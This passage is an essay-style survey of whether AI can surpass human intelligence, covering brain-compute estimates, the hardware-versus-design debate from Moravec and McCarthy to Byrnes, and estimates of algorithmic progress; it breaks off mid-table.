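AI developers have made most of their recent progress with trained neural networks. They know fully how a network is made, because they choose its structure, its training data and the rule for adjusting its numerical parameters. But training sets the values of those parameters, and developers know only part of how the finished network works. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes follow the steps by which a network reaches an answer. They have worked out the entire procedure for some very small networks doing simple tasks, but not for a large language model. No generally accepted theory of cognition fills the gap.

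This has not prevented developers from extending the method. Chalmers expected that if machine learning produced human-level AI, people would soon "improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process". A developer can extend the process by training a larger network, using more data or training for longer, without being able to explain what any of the network's numbers does. Improving the algorithm takes new ideas, but researchers can test an idea by training one network with it and another without it, then comparing the results. Both approaches have brought large gains below the human level, so it is reasonable to expect some gains above it.

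LessWrong, a website for discussion of AI and rationality, summarises Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of features that would make a human-level AI easy to extend. People could give such an AI more hardware, faster communication between its parts, and longer chains of successive steps. They could also duplicate it, and the copies would start with the same goals. None of these changes requires knowing how the AI works. The list also includes editing the AI. Knowing how it works would help with this, because someone who knows which part causes a mistake can change that part alone. Without that knowledge, people can only retrain the network, or make changes and see what happens.

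Developers who do not understand why a recipe works will also find it hard to know how much further it can improve their systems. Without a theory that explains why a scaling law has held so far, they have no guarantee that it will hold for a training run a thousand times as large. If progress stopped, they would have to try one variation after another, whereas a theory might let them work out what was missing.

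A more accurate emulation is only a better likeness of one person. A network trained to predict human writing may have a similar limit, because it also learns to reproduce human output, but it learns from the writing of millions of people and could combine what they know. Understanding the mathematics also helps a network predict the next line of a correct proof, even where most people don't understand it. And developers can continue training the network on problems with checkable answers, such as programs that either run correctly or fail. This training rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them. It is less clear how such training would exceed human judgement in work whose quality only people can judge.

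### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning cannot reach the human level in the first place. It claims to prove that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow explosively as the problem gets larger. For example, a computer doing a billion steps per second would solve a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second if it took 100³ steps, but would need about 40 trillion years if it took 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

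They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that exists or that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program, no larger than her computer can store, that produces human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. In symbols, when the program *A* meets a situation *s*, it must satisfy

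Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, chance is 1 per cent, and a program that gets 2 per cent would be good enough. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

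The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable unless a conjecture most computer scientists accept is false.

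Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat chance, one would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that no program works. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method can exist.

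"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" treats its theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because Dr Ingenia has much better conditions than any real engineer. It calls the AI systems that people build in the near future "decoys", which it says may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. It extends this argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning. It also rejects the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because assembling the pieces would mean solving the problem it argues is intractable.

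The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step that replaces situations and behaviours with strings and labels. Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of *human* behaviour, but the strings and labels can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources that resemble nothing a person would do. Her method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on those strings without contradiction. If the theorem instead requires a method that works on every such source, the proof can be valid, but it shows only that some efficiently computable functions are not learnable, which computer scientists have known for decades.

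Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to human behaviour. The same proof would therefore show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is intractable, yet neural networks do learn this. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

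A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. Guerzhoy's example is deciding whether a logical formula is true for some choice of "true" and "false" for its variables. No fast method is known for formulas in general, but there is one for formulas made up only of two-term clauses. Human behaviour also has much structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly follow a grammar when they write. A learning method can have an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. This bias can suit the structure of human behaviour, just as the bias of the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited pictures.

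Someone might repair the proof by finding human behaviour that no method could learn. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy accepts that such cases exist but finds them uninteresting, since failing to guess a secret key is hardly a failure to think like a person. Another repair would rely on the idea that people can carry out any algorithm. He doubts that they can do so in their heads, because working memory is limited, and if they use pen and paper, their intermediate steps could be included in the training data, making the learning easier.

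This reply defeats the proof, but it does not show that human-like cognition is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Nobody has described human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms, so neither side can currently prove its case in this way. Even a sound version of the theorem would not directly refute the extension premise, which is about what happens if human-level AI exists. But it would make machine learning a less likely source of that AI and emulation a more likely one, and emulation is the method that doesn't extend by itself.

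A proof about human-likeness would also not rule out AI that is as able as people but does not resemble them. For example, a chess program can beat a human grandmaster without playing like one.

### Limits at the human level

An opponent could accept all this and still hold that no system can be much more intelligent than people. Chalmers considered this possibility and replied that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit so recently. McDermott, though sceptical about superintelligence, granted that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to sustain a civilisation were also the maximum possible.

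Chalmers argued that even if the best possible methods of thinking were close to human ones, speed and numbers could take AI far beyond any person. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This example is extreme, since it would require a speed-up of about 160 million, sixteen times Bostrom's estimate of how much faster digital components are than neurons. But even at a thousand times human speed, the thinking for such a project would take less than two days, although building and testing the bomb would take far longer.

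People might instead be at a local maximum, like a walker on top of a hill with higher mountains elsewhere. Every small step from there leads down, so a method that improves minds by small steps would get stuck. Chalmers thought this unlikely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways. If each of ten independent changes had an even chance of making a mind worse, the chance that all ten did would be about one in a thousand, and with a hundred changes it would be around one in 10³⁰. This calculation understates the chance of being stuck, because evolution has been selecting among small changes for a very long time and may already have used up many of the easy improvements. His stronger reply is that designers are not restricted to small steps. If they see a promising kind of mind that is very different from existing ones, they can try to build it directly, which he called "hill-leaping".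 What counts as a small step also depends on how the mind is built. A brain emulation might be hard to improve by small changes, while a trained network of equal ability might be easy to improve because its developers could make it larger.

A third possibility is that more intelligent systems could exist but people can build minds only up to their own level. Chalmers found this implausible because, without some reason for the limit to fall at exactly that point, it would be a coincidence. Selmer Bringsjord offered a reason from the theory of computation. He argued that a machine that can compute only what a Turing machine can will never create one that can compute more, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that greater intelligence does not require a more powerful class of computation. If people are equivalent to Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary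 people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it. If people are not equivalent, their brains must use some natural process that goes beyond computation, and engineers might learn to use it too.

A maker also does not have to be as intelligent as what it makes. Evolution produced people even though it has no intelligence or understanding.

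## Whether hardware or knowledge of the design is what is lacking

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI falls short of people because computers are too weak or because nobody knows how to program them. The answer affects how quickly AI could pass the human level. If researchers find the right design only after computers are more than powerful enough to run it, they could scale it up immediately on existing hardware.

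### Old computers and missing ideas

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed that the ideas were missing. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He had held this view for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec, his former student, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy used to joke that AI was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins.

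McCarthy's rule was that if computers need a great deal of calculation to match people at some task, their programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. A human chess player splits a position into parts, studies each one, and then considers how they affect one another. Chess programs treated the position as a whole and made up for it with thousands of times as much calculation as a person. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did many millions of times as much. In the board game Go, extra calculation was not enough, and programs were still very weak when McCarthy wrote. Go programs have since beaten the best players, but they used both new learning methods and far more practice than any person could get, so the result can support either view of whether hardware or knowledge was lacking.

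The rule is incomplete because people are not aware of how much calculation their brains do. A chess player notices considering a few dozen moves, but not the work that billions of neurons do to pick them out. Moravec made this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with readers of one of his articles. He thought McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious thought, when most thought is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second.

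Whereas McCarthy thought programmers lacked knowledge of how to build a mind, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was concerned that machines lacked knowledge about the world. He told the magazine Discover that early programs could do logical proofs or pass a calculus course, but that researchers got stuck on common sense when they turned to simple stories. One project had classified a couple of million facts, such as that people live in houses, but it could not answer the questions of a three-year-old. A computer has trouble explaining why somebody would want to stay dry in the rain, because the same person wants to get wet in the shower. People could solve Minsky's problem by typing in facts for decades, or by finding a design that learns them itself.

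In 2010 Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck, by which he meant the kind of knowledge McCarthy had in mind. He added that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec came to the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow to judge distances from a pair of camera images in real time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves at the same pace as its researchers' computers. His evidence came mostly from computer vision. A computer that executes one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could follow a white line, one with 100 MIPS could follow a road, and one with 10,000 MIPS could find objects in a cluttered heap.

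To estimate how much a whole mind would need, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the estimate for the retina gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, which played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

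Moravec then extended the historical curve of computing power per dollar and concluded that cheap machines with the power of a brain would appear in the 2020s. Kurzweil extrapolated similarly and in 2005 predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote that this date depended on when people could emulate an entire brain, and that most neuroscientists seemed to find the date overoptimistic.

Neither forecaster thought that hardware was enough by itself. As Shulman and Sandberg explain in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Moravec, Solomonoff and others also assumed that once computing power equal to a brain's was inexpensive, people would probably write the software within two decades. Someone who agrees with McCarthy can accept all the hardware projections and still reject that assumption.

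The hardware half of Moravec's forecast has held up well. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, close to his figure for a brain. But nobody has run a human-level AI on one. Either Moravec underestimated the brain's computing power, or something besides hardware was also missing.

### Did faster computers cause the progress?

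Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but AI made much less progress than its founders had expected. Moravec's explanation was that the machines AI researchers used became much cheaper over this period but no faster, staying at about 1 MIPS.

Hanson questioned whether Moravec's examples were typical. Progress had followed improvements in hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec's examples may therefore show only that faster computers help with problems limited by computer speed.

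Hanson also asked whether Moravec would give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest, since that should speed up progress if computing power drives it. Moravec answered with a small model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The computers must become a million times as powerful, which takes 20 years. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on hardware, their computers reach the required power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

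On that answer, a project with enough hardware can still fail for lack of attempts, so someone still has to make discoveries, which take people and time. Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait until hardware was cheap, and then hire millions of people. Moravec still maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got a million times as much.

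The two views can be reconciled. A finished design might run on an old computer, as McCarthy believed, even though people need much faster computers to find it. Researchers who can run a thousand experiments a week will probably come across good ideas sooner than those who can run one.

### How to estimate the brain's computation

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose from 10¹² operations per second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from comparing the retina and the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. In the commentary on his article, Sandberg got 10¹⁶ by counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

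Joe Carlsmith made a more thorough attempt in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method is to count the operations needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through its connections to other neurons, called synapses. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second is

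10¹¹ neurons × (10³ to 10⁴) synapses × (0.1 to 1) spikes = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to calculate the effect of each spike arriving at a synapse, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Sandberg had assumed 100 spikes a second, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate.

This range depends on Carlsmith's guesses that the changes by which a brain learns fit within it, and that slower or less precise signals, such as diffusing chemicals, add little to it. He acknowledges that some very detailed models of single neurons would raise the total to about 10²¹. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary.

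Another method is to find a program that does the same job as part of the brain and scale it up, as Moravec did. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Image recognition gives lower figures. One efficient network uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ per second at a human pace of ten pictures a second. Carlsmith, who calls his assumptions for this calculation "very made-up", supposes that matching human accuracy would take a hundred times as many operations and that the brain uses a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of its capacity for the job. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

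Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and presumably erases far fewer. Carlsmith also briefly considered using the rate at which information travels around the brain to estimate its computing capacity.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These figures estimate how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Similarly, a bridge made of 100,000 bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

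Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that engineers who understood the brain's method of learning could program it directly, which would take far less computation than simulating neurons. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives the example of a laptop multiplying numbers, which takes vastly longer if the laptop simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator than if it multiplies them directly. Another example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's emulator, designed to reproduce the console's behaviour perfectly, struggled to keep up on a 3,000-megahertz computer, while less faithful emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes therefore thinks 10¹⁴ operations per second are more than enough for a human-level AI, and he put a 75 per cent chance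 on one RTX 4090 being able to run such an AI at human speed.

A reader replying to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that such a chip reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix arithmetic, which multiplies large, completely filled grids of numbers. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so a chip imitating them would do scattered operations, which it performs much more slowly. The objection is weaker if the brain's method can be rewritten to suit the chip, but nobody knows whether it can.

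### Running a mind and training one

Large AI developers now have clusters of 100,000 or more chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, such a cluster can do 10²⁰. Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, in which case the cluster could run 100,000 minds at human speed. If the brain needs 10¹⁷, the cluster could run 1,000, and if it needs 10²¹, only a tenth of one. Real programs use only part of a cluster's rated speed, but hardware to *run* a human-level AI is probably still not scarce.

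Enough hardware to run a human-level AI may not be enough to produce one, because training a system means running it a huge number of times. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, played about 5 million games against itself. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 570 years to play that many.

Human development suggests that training could take little compute. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), which the cluster could do in under three hours. But *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that the ratio of training compute to running speed looks about ten million times higher when extrapolated from the language models of 2023 than when estimated from brains. At that higher ratio, the same system would need 10³¹ operations, which would take the cluster more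 than 3,000 years. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference. Evolution may have given the brain a large head start that the thirty-year estimate omits, or the brain may learn in a much better way than current AI systems do.

Hardware and knowledge of the design are partly interchangeable. Carlsmith observes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. A developer with a poor training method needs more chips to get the same result.

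### A small core of intelligence

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that someone will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a better way to learn that large language models lack. He expects one gaming chip to be enough to train a human-level AI that uses it, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Most people who work on AI safety expect human-level AI to need much more compute.

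Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units, each with about six layers. He regards it as more or less one learning procedure that starts with random settings. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with no change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on any of them can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is an important learning algorithm left to find.

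One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed for over a century to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but this does not mean that the proof must be long.

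One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* raised the opposite difficulty, asking why anybody should be expected to find the brain's algorithm within the next decade if language models stall, given that neuroscience is an old field. Another reader answered that researchers have only recently been able to afford the experiments. That reader estimated that the computation in a human lifetime is about 3 × 10²³ operations and costs roughly $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. This is a new form of Moravec's argument, because cheap hardware matters for discovering the design even if the design needs very little hardware to run.

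Byrnes expects that once his hypothetical AI first does something impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating human text, so it can be useful long before it understands things as well as people do. But an AI that has to work everything out for itself would be of little use until it had nearly reached the human level. By then, Byrnes argues, its makers would have solved the hard problems, and they could add neurons, speed it up, and make copies that share what they learn. In his account, the AI would reach superintelligence this way even if it did nothing to improve itself.

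But developers could use extra size and speed to make up for a weaker design before AI reaches the human level, and then these advantages would not all arrive together afterwards. Byrnes replies that if progress is slow, something specific must be letting the AI do impressive work while keeping it from becoming superintelligent throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think what that would be. This is not strong evidence, since nobody has found the design yet and its obstacles are hard to predict.

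He also compares the expected jump to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and says that it needed little extra work to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that this step took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. An increase of 300 times would be a minor obstacle if a human-level AI needs only one gaming chip, since any company could easily buy 300 of them, but if it needs the world's largest cluster, building 300 times as much hardware may take many years.

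### Is there one design to find?

McCarthy described intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, some of which researchers had learned to program and some of which they had not. He did not expect a single discovery to supply the rest. His joke about Newtons and Einsteins implies that at least five major advances were still needed.

The genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but only loosely. Moravec noted that people have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, so the genome cannot specify each connection, and learning must supply most of the detail. But a few billion bits are several hundred megabytes, enough for a very complicated program. One of Byrnes's readers suspected that parts of the algorithm also lie outside the genes, in the machinery that builds the brain. So although there is a compact recipe for a brain, it may still be too complicated for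 a few people to guess.

Another reader pointed out that several quite different kinds of neural network perform about as well as the transformer, the kind behind today's language models, but not much better. The reader took this to mean that the exact design matters little and that most gains come from scaling. A different explanation is that all these networks share a limitation because researchers train them in much the same way.

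There may be nothing fundamental left to find in the cortex. The same reader cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another reader, who had modelled other parts of the brain, agreed that the cortex and the transformer seem to do the same type of thing, and thought the missing parts were more likely to be outside the cortex. On this view, human-level AI would be a language model with some additions, and its developers would already have most of the design.

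### A few insights or many pieces

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about these questions at length in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights account for most of what makes a mind powerful. He argued that chimpanzee and human brains are built on nearly the same plan, but only humans have travelled to the Moon, so a small difference in design can greatly change what a mind achieves.

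His later remarks about hardware are more extreme than McCarthy's. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes him as guessing that a superintelligence could probably program a 286, a computer chip from 1982, to think as well and as fast as a person. He also said he would not be surprised if human programmers managed it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. The claim about the 286 is hard to believe. The chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and one critic argued that it could not perform even a few operations on each pixel of a video in real time.

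Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mainly from the many facts, skills and methods it has collected, and less from its overall architecture. He regarded intelligence as a name for many separate abilities, each with its own tools. This made him sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky took Cyc's slow progress as a sign that its approach was wrong.

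The two men therefore disagreed about what would happen when AI reached the human level. If Yudkowsky is right, a small team could find the last insight it needs and have a system that improves at nearly everything at once. That system might pass the human level within weeks or less and leave every competitor far behind. If Hanson is right, no single discovery makes that much difference. AI would overtake people in one occupation after another as thousands of firms added content and tools. Because firms buy, sell and copy these, no one team would get very far ahead. Superhuman AI could still arrive, but progress would not suddenly speed up at the human level.

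Language models provide some evidence for both sides. One general method of training produces a system that can translate, write programs and prove theorems, and almost nobody now expects to reach human-level AI by entering facts by hand. This fits what the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. But Hanson's view is closer to what happened in two other respects. The systems owe their abilities to an enormous amount of human writing, and companies with thousands of employees have built them through a long series of improvements.

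Byrnes can reply that language models are not the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. He thinks a future AI would learn a new job as a person does. He says that people who expect language models to reach that point, when asked how an AI might learn to run a restaurant, tend to describe a project to collect records from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for practice, which is not how any human owner learns. Some of his readers saw no important difference, since in both cases an automated process produces an AI that can do the job. The difference matters in practice if collecting the records is slow or expensive, because each new occupation then adds to the time AI takes to surpass people in general.

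### Observations that would separate the views

A human-level AI that fits on a gaming chip would not by itself show whether hardware or knowledge of the design had been lacking. If developers first reached the human level on a giant cluster and then spent ten years making the system smaller, McCarthy would have been right that modest computers are enough, and Moravec would have been right that people had to wait for powerful ones. But if a small group with a few cheap chips trained an AI from scratch that could learn unfamiliar intellectual work as well as a person, and did so before the largest clusters had produced anything similar, knowledge would have been what was lacking. There would then be a very large hardware overhang, meaning far more hardware than the new design needed.

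The opposite result would be human-level AI from a larger version of today's systems, with many small improvements but no new principle. Several prominent researchers think this will not happen. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling language models won't be enough for human-level AI, though it also reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Byrnes goes further and says that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He accepts that he could be proved wrong and expects to find out "quite soon".

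One could decide between Yudkowsky and Hanson by looking at how a system's abilities improve when its developer changes the learning method but keeps the data and compute fixed. If one change makes the system much better at law, chemistry and running a business at once, the developer has found something like a core of intelligence. If each field improves only after people supply data, tools and practice problems for that field, the system lacked content, and it will pass human experts in some fields years before it does in others.

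## What computing power and new methods have each contributed so far

People can cite the same seventy years of history to argue either that AI lacked the right design or that it lacked computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued for computing power, attributing the success of general methods over hand-built knowledge to the steady fall in the price of computation.

Computers improve little during the few years a research project lasts, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the subject, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. Sutton accepted that this always helps at first. But the added knowledge makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computing power, so the program stops improving while computers get many times faster. Someone then overtakes it with a simpler program that relies on learning or on search (trying out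 many possibilities).

Most chess researchers had been working on methods that used the game's special structure, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s DARPA, an American military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in what they knew about words and the human vocal tract, but lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but trained neural networks have since replaced those programs.

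This record counts against the view that understanding has to come first. The people who knew most about chess or phonetics did not build the best programs, and their knowledge eventually became a hindrance.

One reply is that the winning methods also had to be discovered. Sutton partly accepts this when he says that progress in speech recognition and games depended on both cheaper computers and finding a way to use them well. In Go, finding one took a long time. A Go position has around 250 legal moves and a chess position around 30, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion positions in Go but only 810,000 in chess. Faster computers were not enough to overcome this. Researchers also had to find out how a program could learn, by playing against itself, to judge who was winning. Modern vision networks also contain a little built-in knowledge. Sutton mentions convolution,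 which is in effect the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. His examples count against building in knowledge of chess or phonetics, but researchers still had to discover how a machine can learn.

New methods can also make it possible to use more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, think this was the main contribution of research on network design between 2019 and 2025. As networks grow and training runs get longer, the signals used to adjust the network's parameters can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small run, but a large run fails without it.

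### How researchers divide the credit

Suppose a model from 2022 needed 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain test score and a model from 2024 needed 100. If they differ only in method, better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of ten in two years, or a little over three each year. Researchers usually compare many models at once by fitting a formula that relates performance to compute and release date, then using it to estimate how much compute later methods save.

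In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published the best-known estimate of how much compute better methods have saved. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. From 2012 to 2023 the total saving was about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew roughly ten-million-fold. The estimate relied on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, in which case the estimate can attribute gains from one to the other. Ho himself wrote in an Epoch AI post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the true growth rate of efficiency might be as much as nine times slower.

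A more recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests are useful for only a year or two, because early models all fail them and later ones all pass. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. A model has an even chance on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score rises or falls smoothly on either side. GPT-4, from 2023, gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 2.65. They then assumed that

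capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* measures the quality of its method.

To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta had trained four sizes in each generation by the same recipe, so any difference in capability within a generation should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for each year's leading models, which rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would have taken about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9). New methods therefore cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year.

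The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods would account for a little over half of the gain. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to about 4.5 times as much training compute each year, close to the growth other researchers have measured directly.

The estimate depends heavily on *k*. The lower *k* is, the less compute contributed and the more methods must have contributed. LLaMA 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold saving in compute each year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean that methods contributed nothing. They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check.

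In the later post for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes improvements in the training that follows a model's initial training on text. But he found the implications hard to believe. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that.

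### Methods that pay off mainly at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving. They began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers and compared the compute it needed to reach a fixed prediction error. A newer way of marking each word's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Rearranging the step that keeps signals inside the network at a steady size reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and a better rule for adjusting the numbers reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Changing the schedule for the size of those adjustments made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

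Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that was common in language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can access all the earlier words directly. Multiplying the separate savings together, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When the researchers measured the whole change at once, the saving was a factor of 7.9. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

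Adding published estimates for inventions the researchers had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76. The 22,000 figure is nearly 300 times as large.

Much of the gap could disappear if some new methods save more compute in larger runs. For example, the error of the hypothetical method described earlier falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the error of a new method falls by a quarter instead, and both methods start with an error of 100.

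| Compute | Error with old method | Error with new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | none |
| 1,000 | 51 | 42 | about 7,400 | 7-fold |
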